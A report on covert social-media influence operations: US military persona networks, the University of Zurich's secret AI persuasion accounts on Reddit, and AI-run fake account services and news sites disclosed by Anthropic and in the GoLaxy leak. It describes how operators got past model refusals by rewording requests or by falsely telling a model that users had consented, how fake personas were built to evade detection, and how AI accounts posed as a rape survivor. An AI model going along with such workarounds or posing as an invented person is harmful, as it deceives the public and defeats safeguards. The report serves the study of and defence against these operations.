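In the American case, the sponsor became known years before the accounts did. A federal procurement notice, *Online Persona Management Service* (2010), sought software for 50 users with 10 personas each, or 500 invented people in total. Every persona needed a background, a history and an online presence that made sense technically, culturally and geographically. Each user had to be able to operate several personas from one workstation.

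The notice was a "sources sought" notice, which agencies use to find out which companies could supply something, without committing to buy it. In March 2011 the American blog emptywheel quoted an interview in which Bill Speaks, a spokesman for US Central Command (Centcom), acknowledged that the Air Force had a contract for persona-management software. Centcom directs American military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. The figures of 50 users and 10 personas come from the earlier notice and may not match what the Air Force bought.

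Ten personas per user is several times the two or three that JTRIG staff said they could maintain convincingly. Software could help with some of their problems, for example by keeping each persona's history in one place for a colleague who had to take over. In 2011 it would have been much less help to an operator who couldn't write idiomatic Pashto. The notice shows only what the military wanted, and there is no public record of how many personas its staff ran or whether anyone believed in them.

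### "Unheard Voice"

Evidence of actual accounts came in August 2022, after Twitter and Meta had removed two overlapping sets and given researchers part of the data. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) found that the accounts had been used in a series of covert campaigns over almost five years to promote American interests and attack Russia, China and Iran. The researchers called these campaigns the most extensive covert pro-Western operation on social media that open-source investigators had examined.

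Twitter's data contained 299,566 tweets by 146 accounts. Some of these belonged to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, an older American messaging campaign that acknowledged its sponsor, and the researchers set them aside. Just before publication Twitter added another 24 accounts and 103,385 tweets. Meta supplied 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The researchers sorted the covert accounts by audience:

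| Audience | Twitter accounts | Facebook pages | Facebook profiles | Instagram accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | 12 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Iran | 21 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Afghanistan | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Arabic-speaking Middle East | 30 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The Middle East set also included one Facebook group. The four sets contain 69 Twitter accounts, fewer than half of the original 146, so the larger figure overstates the size of the covert network. The sets contain 18 Facebook pages in total, two more than Meta supplied, and the study does not explain the difference.

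Many of the accounts belonged to invented people linked to front organizations. Ten accounts in the Central Asian set posed as news outlets and listed invented people as their administrators. Those people's accounts then posted the outlets' stories in local groups. One outlet, Intergazeta, copied articles, with small changes, from the BBC's Russian service and other publishers. It also ran literal Russian translations of English articles, which read as if no native speaker had written them.

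The clearest signs of coordination were in the timing. Accounts in three of the four sets posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which people typing by hand would not do. The Afghan and Central Asian accounts also tended to post at intervals of 15 or 30 minutes. Some operators tried to hide the coordination by leaving hours or days between identical posts or by changing the captions. Others were careless. In September 2021, an account posing as an individual and a supposedly separate Facebook page published the same video about Yemen, with the same caption, two minutes apart.

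All four sets were busiest between about 12:00 and 18:00 GMT. That is morning and early afternoon in Florida, where Centcom has its headquarters, but also late afternoon and evening in Baghdad, when real Iraqis might be online. The timing shows that somebody was scheduling posts, but not who it was.

The researchers connected some of the accounts through their profile pictures. They recognised several faces as AI-generated from glitches around the ears and from eyes in the same central position in every picture. Other operators made collages, in one case by putting a new face on a torso from a 2012 fashion blog. Collages can be harder to catch, because a search for the original photograph may not find the altered version.

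One of the generated faces led to the best clue about the sponsor. A Facebook page whose Arabic name means "Discoverer" used the face to pose as an Iraqi man, and a Twitter account had the same name and face. Archived copies showed that before May 2021 the Twitter account had used a different picture, given its location as Florida and said it belonged to Centcom. Its operator appears to have turned an official account into a persona.

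Other clues pointed the same way but were weaker. Accounts in several sets shared articles from websites that named Centcom as their sponsor, and one outlet posted a Russian translation of a news bulletin from the American embassy in Tajikistan. A real Iranian who disliked the government in Tehran might also share such articles, so sharing one is not evidence that someone was employed to do it. The embassy translation is more suspicious because it linked to an article, and other accounts in the set later shared the same excerpt from that article.

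The researchers did not conclude that Centcom ran the covert network because, as they explained in Lawfare, they could not make a strong connection between the openly military material and the covert accounts. Twitter had given the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain, while Meta named only the United States. When the study came out, neither company had publicly identified an organisation or shared the technical evidence behind its judgement. The study does not link the British part of Twitter's label to JTRIG.

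The accounts attracted very little attention. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the American military. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory took this as evidence that inauthentic tactics achieve little, although a comparison of a few accounts can't show that openness was why those two had more followers.

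Two Facebook videos were exceptions and reached hundreds of thousands of views, but one was about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. In another exception, the Russian state outlet Sputnik embedded an Instagram post from Dariche News, one of the network's Persian-language fronts. A rater could cite that embed to argue for Category Four on the Breakout Scale, even though Dariche News had hardly any followers.

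### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

Two years after *Unheard Voice*, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) established that the American military had run an anti-vaccine campaign. It began in the spring of 2020, and its operators posed as Filipinos to disparage the masks, test kits and vaccine that China was supplying. They also spread the claim among Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the Chinese vaccine contained pork gelatin and was therefore forbidden. Sinovac, the manufacturer, has denied using any pig products. *Unheard Voice* had described no vaccine campaign, and the four regions it covered did not include the Philippines.

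Reuters had much better evidence of who sponsored the network than of how large it was. Its reporters interviewed more than two dozen people, including current and former officials and military contractors, and a senior Defense Department official acknowledged the secret propaganda against China's vaccine. They also reviewed an internal document from X, formerly Twitter. The company had used IP addresses and browser data to identify more than 150 fake accounts that Centcom and its contractors ran from Tampa, Florida. Outside researchers could not have done this, because only the platform has these records.

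The evidence for the Philippine accounts was less direct. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Nearly all dated from the summer of 2020 and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus." X then determined from activity patterns and internal data that the accounts were part of a coordinated bot campaign. But their link to the Pentagon depends on the officials' descriptions, and a few of the 300 could have belonged to someone else who disliked China.

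The persona software that the military sought in 2010 was meant to prevent this kind of exposure. An account with a geographically consistent online presence would not have led X to Tampa. There is no evidence that these operators used that software. According to a person who knew of the review, a later Pentagon audit found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had done too little to hide where the accounts came from. More careful operators might have been harder to trace.

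The campaign's effect is unknown. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated. The campaign is one of several possible causes. A controversy over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos distrust vaccination, and the Chinese vaccine had been available only since March. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, said she was sure that many people had died of COVID unnecessarily. She had not known about the operation, and her remark does not help to estimate how many of those deaths, if any, it caused.

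The approval process also differed from JTRIG's. The Pentagon had previously needed embassy officials' consent for peacetime psychological operations. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when acting against China or Russia. At least six senior diplomats objected to the vaccine campaign but could not stop it. One officer involved told Reuters that the question had been how to "drag China through the mud", and that nobody was looking at it as a matter of public health.

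The Pentagon has since withdrawn parts of Esper's order and restricted messaging aimed at whole populations, but it has not given up covert influence. In February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to keep providing such services.

### What the platforms did

Facebook knew about the military's accounts long before the public did. In the summer of 2020, its executives told the Pentagon that their staff had easily identified the fake accounts and that the accounts broke the company's rules. According to two people familiar with the exchange, the military replied that many of them were used for counter-terrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. The military promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID, and some of the accounts stayed active.

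The vaccine posts continued anyway. Soon after Joe Biden took office in January 2021, Facebook officials complained to his National Security Council over Zoom, and by that spring the council had ordered the military to stop. Reuters still found anti-vaccine posts from April and other deceptive COVID messages from the summer. A private complaint may have been the quickest way to reach someone able to end the whole operation, including its accounts on other platforms, but it left users in the targeted countries unaware that the posts came from the American military.

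The public removals came in July and August 2022, about two years after Facebook's first warning. The Independent's *Facebook, Twitter, others crack down on covert pro-US social media influence campaigns* reported the researchers' view that platforms had never before found and taken down a covert operation promoting American interests abroad. Meta confirmed to the news site The Record that it had removed a network of American origin for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. In its quarterly threat report that November, Meta wrote that it had found links between the network and individuals associated with the US military, but it did not say that the military had ordered the operation.

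X removed the 300 Philippine accounts only after Reuters asked about them, roughly three years after the campaign ended. The British accounts seem to have lasted even longer. When Softpedia reported on Al-Bassam's findings in July 2016, @2009iranfree was still online and its lurl.me links were still visible, although GCHQ had already taken down the link shortener.

Because the campaign ran on several platforms, removal by one company did not end it. YouTube suspended most of the Central Asian accounts that *Unheard Voice* found there, but the invented news outlets were still active on Telegram and the Russian networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki when the study came out.

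## The University of Zurich's hidden AI accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to argue with people on a Reddit forum under invented identities, without telling them that a machine had written the comments. This was a covert influence operation in form, but it promoted no cause, because the models argued against whatever opinion a user had posted. The researchers eventually gave the forum's moderators a list of their accounts and a draft of their results. The public can therefore see much more of how this operation worked than of the British and American networks, which outsiders had to piece together from leaks, leftover accounts and interviews.

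### How the experiment worked

The forum, r/changemyview, has about 3.8 million members. Members post opinions they accept may be flawed, and others try to argue them out of those opinions. If a reply shifts the poster's view, the poster awards its author a "delta" (∆). The deltas give persuasion researchers a record of which replies changed someone's view. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-generated text.

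The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automatic process. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the Generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the Personalization condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Replies in both conditions came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. The Community Aligned condition used a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had already earned deltas.

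The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winning reply after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours, presumably because an instant 200-word reply would have looked suspicious.

The team tried to launch 34 accounts, and 13 survived Reddit's early removals, according to Ho's (2025) Washington Post report, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The moderators reported about 1,700 comments and The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported 1,783, while the archive the moderators later released holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The researchers told users that the surviving accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day. That must be the total for all 13, because 1,700 comments over four months is about 14 a day. A typical account therefore commented about once a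 day, a rate any human enthusiast could manage.

### Invented lives and human review

*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listed some of the people the accounts had claimed to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

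The team allowed the models to do this. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a prompt from the team's planning documents that banned "lying about facts and real events" but let the model make up a persona and past experiences. This distinction fails in practice because readers of a debate about sexual violence will treat an invented first-person story of assault as a real event and as evidence.

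Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the released archive and found that 43% of the comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity. Three quarters cited outside sources, and 93% contained some disagreement with the other person. Earlier studies found that most comments written by people on the forum made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed labelled the archive with a language model, so their percentages are approximate, and they did not compare the comments with human replies in the same discussions.

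A moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against impersonation (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). In this report's terms, however, the reported examples were personas rather than impersonations.

The researchers said they wrote none of the comments but checked every one for harm. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, found that their plan allowed this check "before or shortly after" publication, so users could have read a harmful comment before any researcher did. Reviewers were also supposed to delete any comment that mentioned its AI origin and drop that discussion from the data. The review therefore helped hide the AI as well as protect users, and it did not remove the rape survivor's story.

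The accounts don't meet the definition of an AI swarm. The draft describes a fixed process in which each reply answered one post. It mentions no way for accounts to support one another or revise their tactics, and no record of the personal details each account had already given.

### Did the comments change minds?

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
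| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The baseline is the share of people's direct replies to a post that earned a delta at any point in the exchange that followed. On these figures, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

The differences between the AI conditions are the most reliable part of the result because the software randomly assigned posts to them. Personalization and Generic scored almost the same, so the experiment gives no real evidence that profiling users helped. Extra training on successful comments seems to have made the replies worse.

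The comparison with people is much weaker. Nobody assigned posts to human writers at random, and the human baseline gives a hasty two-line reply the same weight as one that took an hour. Munger objected that the study controlled for neither effort nor truthfulness. Willison made a similar point about the AI accounts' invented biographies. The accounts' success might show only that debaters who are allowed to make up personal stories beat those who stick to their own lives, whether the writer is a person or a machine.

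The draft partly answers the objection about effort by comparing the accounts with expert users, who had earned at least 30 deltas before the comparison year and posted at least 30 comments during it. The Personalization rate was higher than that of about 98% of these experts. The comparison does not control for truthfulness, since the accounts invented life stories and the experts presumably did not.

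Munger's other main criticism was that the researchers dropped every post that had since disappeared, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on. If unpersuaded users were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The missing posts probably don't explain the whole effect, though Munger thought they could. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas. Even if the missing posts produced none, the rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6%, still more than twice the baseline. The Decoder counted 137 deltas in total, so some of the missing posts probably produced deltas too.

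A delta is also an uncertain measure of persuasion. The poster decides whether to award one and may do so for a small concession, and the draft reports no later check on whether opinions stayed changed. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, criticised the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or the way the reward system works. Some of the persuaded users may have been bots. Those who were people had come to the forum to have their views challenged, so persuasion rates would probably be lower among people arguing about politics elsewhere.

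The accounts probably earned deltas more often than ordinary members, but the study can't show how much of that advantage came from the models' arguments and how much from the constant drafting and the lies.

### Who noticed the accounts

Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts within the first two weeks, so they could still see the forum but other members could not see their posts. The other 13 kept posting. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that, according to a Reddit spokesperson, the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. That is consistent with the figure of 21, but Reddit's public statements do not explain how it detected those accounts. Reddit caught them without discovering that there was an experiment. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted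 Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment beforehand.

According to the draft, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. But Logan MacGregor, a user who later became a moderator, recalled in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that he had recognised one account as a bot. He took it for part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, although its comments made little sense as one, and he did not report it. The draft's claim may still be literally true, since he did not report his suspicion, but the lack of complaints is poor evidence that the accounts fooled everybody. MacGregor doubted that a report would have helped much, because the moderators already had a backlog.

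The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators on 17 March 2025, as their study plan required. They then answered questions and handed over their ethics paperwork. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, waited for its reply and told the forum's members on 26 April. An operator with no paper to publish would have had no reason to tell the moderators, and JTRIG's infiltration of hacktivist groups became public only through a leak.

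### The ethical dispute

Critics objected mainly that nobody had agreed to take part. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The university had described the risks to users as minimal, but the bioethicist Samia Hurst argued in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people in a study must be informed even of small risks.

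The profiling drew separate criticism. The team's prompt falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent and donated their data, and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. Munger concluded that the researchers had lied to the model to get around its safeguards. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about possible violations of data protection law.

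The moderators also objected that the researchers had changed the study's design without consulting the ethics committee again. The committee had considered a study of arguments based on values, but the team switched to personalised arguments. The committee had called even the original plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules fully. Such advice is not legally binding in Zurich. The researchers later cited the committee's approval in their defence, but had admitted to breaking the forum's rule against AI comments.

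The researchers argued that the deception was necessary because people who know they are in a persuasion study may read more warily, and a real manipulator would not warn them. They also considered their comments negligible beside the roughly 7,000 posted on the forum each day. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and had not experimented on anyone without consent.

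The researchers were right that an archive can't show how people respond to an AI they take for a person, but that justifies little beyond hiding the AI. They didn't need the model to pose as a rape survivor to find out whether it could argue well. The draft describes no condition that ruled out invented experiences, so the study couldn't measure what those experiences added.

Comparing the comments with total traffic also leaves out the damage to the forum itself. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they did not. MacGregor thought such harm to a community, which may not show up as injury to any single member, got too little attention in research ethics. He was one of the few moderators who believed the researchers had meant well.

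The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, writing that the insights were too important to suppress. After the public reaction, the researchers apologised, promised not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. Copies of the draft were already circulating.

### What Reddit has changed since

Reddit banned the remaining accounts, announced legal demands against the university and the researchers, and told Research Live that it had refined its automated detection. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit introduced a rule in March 2026 that requires an account to prove a person is behind it only when Reddit already suspects otherwise.

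Most of the measures that followed targeted spam. By July, Reddit's updated AI systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) added that the company was removing nearly two million fake votes daily and had cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. In August, Reddit gave more moderators access to an AI tool called Rules Hub and restricted what people can see without logging in (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*).

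Marketing is a large part of the problem. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) noted that Reddit is among the sources that AI chatbots cite most often, so a planted recommendation can reach people who never visit the site. Novaknown estimated in November 2026 that buying about 40 cents' worth of votes could lift a planted post into the score range of posts that chatbots quote.

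These measures might not have stopped the Zurich accounts. Systems that look for spam and fake votes would have had little to find in an account that posted one long, relevant argument a day and earned its votes from real readers. Reddit would have used the human check only if it had become suspicious, and the researchers could probably have passed it, because people were running the accounts.

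## Fake accounts and news sites run with AI

The Zurich models profiled users and wrote replies, but fixed software selected the posts the accounts would answer. Many operators give AI even less to do. In 2026 OpenAI described a group that used ChatGPT mostly to write short English comments and draw cartoons about technological competition between the United States and China. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results, and presumably a person decided which account would post what. Since 2025, investigators have found operators who let a model make some of these decisions or had it build the software that ran the accounts.

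### A model that decided when to comment

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) disclosed a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients. Each account had a persona with its own political leanings. The service used Claude to write the personas' comments and to decide whether a persona should comment.

It kept a record of each persona in JSON, a text format that programs can easily read. The Hacker News (2025), quoting Anthropic's full report, wrote that these records covered the persona's attributes, the themes it was meant to push and its past engagement with other accounts. The tasks that Anthropic describes suggest a loop of roughly this kind:

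1. The system showed Claude a post by a real user, along with the details of one persona.
2. Claude weighed the post against the client's political aims and chose whether the persona should like it, share it, comment on it or ignore it.
3. If the choice was to comment, Claude wrote the reply in the persona's voice and native language. If the persona needed a picture, Claude wrote a prompt for one of two image generators and evaluated what came back.
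4. The account acted, and the operators could update its record before the next decision.

The option to ignore posts helps an account pass as a person with limited time and a few strong opinions, because replying to everything looks automated. The record also helps keep a persona consistent, so one that complained about its gas bill in March can still be complaining about it in May. The operators also instructed the accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm, as many real people would.

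At JTRIG's rate of two or three convincing aliases per person, running 100 personas would have taken 33 to 50 people. That comparison probably overstates what the AI achieved, because an account that mostly likes other people's posts takes little effort to maintain, and nobody has published a test of how convincing these personas were.

People still built the system, gave the personas their politics and decided what each client's campaign should promote. The Hacker News reported at least four campaigns, with themes that included the United Arab Emirates as a good place to do business, energy security for European audiences and cultural identity for Iranian audiences. Other accounts backed political figures in Albania and Kenya. Anthropic thought the themes resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a link to any state, and it did not name the people behind the service.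 Anthropic's summary mentions no refusals by Claude.

The service came closer to an AI swarm than the Zurich experiment did, because its personas had lasting identities and a history that could shape what they did next. But there is no evidence that the personas divided tasks or that the system changed its tactics when something failed, so a hundred accounts could have been running the same routine without coordinating.

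According to Anthropic, the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. Engaging may only mean that a persona liked somebody's post, so the figure doesn't show that tens of thousands of people replied or even noticed. Anthropic's summary gives no Breakout category. The company expected services of this kind to become more common, according to a passage quoted in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*.

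Anthropic found the operators with classifiers, which check requests and answers for signs of harm, and with tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so that analysts can look for patterns. The operators sent every small decision about their accounts to Anthropic, which was looking for this kind of use. That may have been a mistake, but no more specific slip is on record.

### An election platform for Malaysia

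In the Malaysian case, Claude was used mainly to build the platform. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The platform posed as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, but its documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

The platform controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Before each account was used in a campaign, it went through an ageing period in which software made it look like a real user's. Ageing weakens one of the simplest clues for an investigator, a crowd of new accounts that all express the same opinion. The software also regularly changed the IP addresses and browser cookies that might have exposed the accounts.

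Much of the accounts' work seems to have been inflating views and likes. Customers could set the number of artificial views for each target, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. The request was in his favour, but it isn't evidence that he or his office made it. For another senior official, the platform's dashboard showed likes and views in the millions. Anthropic could not verify those figures, and the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate them because it was selling artificial popularity.

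The platform also combined census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The profiles centred on race, religion and royalty, Malaysia's most sensitive political subjects. JTRIG's trainers had taught staff to do something similar on a small scale, by looking for existing splits in a group. Anthropic does not describe any message that reached a voter because of these profiles, so they are better evidence of what the platform could prepare than of its effect on an election.

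There was also a fake news outlet, Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dated only from 10 May 2026. It copied reports from real Malaysian publishers, had Claude rewrite them several times and ran them under invented bylines. It also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media, including Xinhua and Sputnik, with their origin removed, so a reader would have taken them for independent Malaysian journalism. A linked YouTube channel had posted one video.

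Claude refused several times, fully or in part. The operators wanted intelligence dossiers containing allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude's research found no support for allegations against the people named, and it identified one dossier as material for political defamation. It also objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The operators then negotiated less explicit wording and kept working towards the same capability.

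Refusal therefore delayed the operators but did not stop the project. A dashboard for managing social media accounts is ordinary software until someone connects it to 1,000 fake personas. A model that refuses mainly because of how a task is described will be easier to get around than one that tracks what the tasks accomplish together.

The human operators chose the targets, set the number of views and looked for customers. They sought a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two on the Breakout Scale because it used several platforms but showed no sign of spreading into real communities.

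Anthropic detected the account internally but doesn't report which behaviour triggered the detection. The operators had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build their dashboards, and Claude for the voter profiles, the news site and the dossiers. That must have made the investigation easier, because once Anthropic had noticed the account, it could trace the domains, servers, code repositories and fake profiles from it.

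### Seventy newsrooms and one advertising agency

Anthropic attributed a network of about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Each site had invented reporters and a matching X account. At least 250 other X accounts posted comments and amplified the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

The operators told Claude to write articles in a fixed format, within exact length limits, and with three or four links to other pages on the same site. The links were meant to improve the site's search ranking. Claude wrote some articles from scratch. For others, it rewrote real journalists' work to suit the politics of a particular audience.

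Two sites could run the same original story with opposite slants. Claude also added politics to stories that had none, or moved a story to an unrelated part of the world without the context that explained it. Readers may struggle to catch this kind of distortion because an article can keep most of its facts, and even a fact-checker who saw only one version might find little to correct.

The network used AI mainly to write. Anthropic's report doesn't show Claude deciding when the X accounts should comment. The people at LKM set the instructions and the political line for each site and arranged for the accounts to spread the links. Anthropic reports no refusals. Perhaps this is because rewriting an article for conservative readers is a normal editorial request, and a model that handles one article at a time has no information about the other 69 sites.

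The network's politics varied from site to site, and Anthropic concluded that they followed whoever was paying, though it could not confirm who the customers were. Its best lead was the coverage of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which generally supported the government's position on mineral deals and on the conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic called this a heavy focus, but the 318 articles it counted made up less than 4% of the total. The behaviour of the X accounts is better evidence of a link to Congo. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas following the network had ties to the country, and the network's Congolese news page was its most shared. That fits a customer with a stake in the conflict, though Anthropic found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

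The most visible mistake came on 11 September 2025, when the network's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had varied the tone by region but not the timing. This alone would not prove much, because independent newspapers often publish the same news-agency report within minutes, with small changes by local editors.

Syndication would not explain the other evidence. LKM had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the commenting accounts were created that June and July. Many had AI-generated profile photos. All the sites shared one installation on a hosting service, and its identifier tied them to a single account. GCHQ had made much the same mistake with lurl.me.

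Anthropic also rated this network Category Two, because most of the articles it found drew little visible response from real readers. The company attributed the low response partly to acting early, before the network could build an audience. However, its report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had some time to find readers, having published for at least two and a half months after the September mistake.

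A single operator in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District ran a fake newsroom by rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce batches of invented stories supporting the Awami League, a party out of power. The operator used a script to schedule the videos on YouTube well in advance.

These operators lacked distribution. Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media carried the material. In the Central African Republic, for instance, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare scripts and posts for a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded in 2017. The station broadcast the content daily and local news outlets carried it, so Anthropic put the operation in Category Four. The operation was less automated than the Malaysian platform, but the station already had listeners.

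### GoLaxy's claims and its known campaigns

Anthropic could examine what its users had asked Claude to do, but the evidence about GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, is more like the sales pitches in JTRIG's catalogue and conference slides.

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. He examined them with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) put the collection online that September. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the leak appeared to come from an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions.

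In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) found from archived pages of GoLaxy's website that the company had been selling public opinion monitoring since at least 2009. The company says its newer product, the Smart Propaganda System (GoPro), follows political debate across social media, profiles the people taking part and produces messages aimed at them. Goldstein and Benson concluded that GoPro could do this through AI personas that adapt to the person they are talking to.

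The documents are much less clear about what GoLaxy had put to use:

| Subject | What GoLaxy's documents contain | What outsiders know about use and effect |
|---|---|---|
| GoPro | Claims that it can target people in real time, write high-quality content and counterattack quickly | It is unclear whether it ever generated and spread propaganda automatically |
| Hong Kong's 2020 security law | A campaign that identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts, then pushed messages playing down opposition to the law | Effect unknown |
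| China's Covid lockdowns | An effort to amplify Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy through fake Facebook accounts | It made little apparent difference, and public opposition later forced a change of policy |
| Taiwan's 2024 election | Messages recommended in December 2023 to exploit differences in public opinion | It is unclear whether GoPro distributed any of them |
| United States | A claim to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, and data on more than 2,000 public figures | Former US officials saw no evidence of a campaign there |

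The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy took part in influence campaigns and wanted to automate them, but poor evidence that it had done so. Most are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong campaign concerned a law passed more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and The New York Times likened the fake Facebook accounts in the Covid campaign to those of Russian troll farms, where people write the posts. The clearest examples of campaigns predate the company's most advanced AI, since its public platform began to use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, only later.

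Goldstein and Benson draw a stronger conclusion from the evidence. In their August 2025 essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) also carried, they wrote that GoLaxy was already conducting subtle, AI-driven manipulation. *The GoLaxy Documents*, their online archive, likewise describes a company that deploys AI propaganda at scale. Benson and Goldstein (2026) wrote in *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas* that GoLaxy uses its profiles to manipulate people through adaptable personas. But Goldstein was more careful in his interview with The Record, where he said such personas were tailored to the individual "in theory".

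The evidence better supports Ohlberg's more cautious conclusion. She described GoLaxy as experimenting with autonomous systems that could produce and spread comments, reposts and likes. The fake accounts identified in its files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. She also described the company as part of a large Chinese industry that sells opinion monitoring to local governments, courts and hospitals, where vendors have good reason to exaggerate how automated their systems are.

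People still do most of the work in that industry. One product, Army Dog, lets administrators assign tasks to human commenters, hand out talking points and coordinate the timing of their posts. Another vendor's product mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. Ohlberg expects AI to make the most difference abroad, because Chinese firms can't find enough people who write foreign languages well. JTRIG had the same shortage in 2011.

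Reports on the leaked papers don't mention a model refusing any request. A refusal would matter less here because GoLaxy can run or adapt an open-weight model itself. The documents also contain too little information about how far the campaigns spread to assign them a Breakout category.

GoLaxy denied to The New York Times that it was building a bot network or had done any work on Hong Kong or elections, and called the newspaper's information "misinformation". It said its products relied mainly on open-source data and involved no special collection of data on American officials. It also said it was an independent business, not affiliated with any government body.

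The last part of that denial is hard to believe. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded GoLaxy, and a state-controlled supercomputing company invested in it. GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. After the newspaper contacted the company, it removed references to its national security work from its website, and Goldstein saw a section on government relationships disappear. None of this shows who ordered a particular campaign. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company, though former US officials told The New York Times that American spy agencies had confirmed its work for Chinese intelligence.

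## AI used to impersonate an activist and to run front organisations

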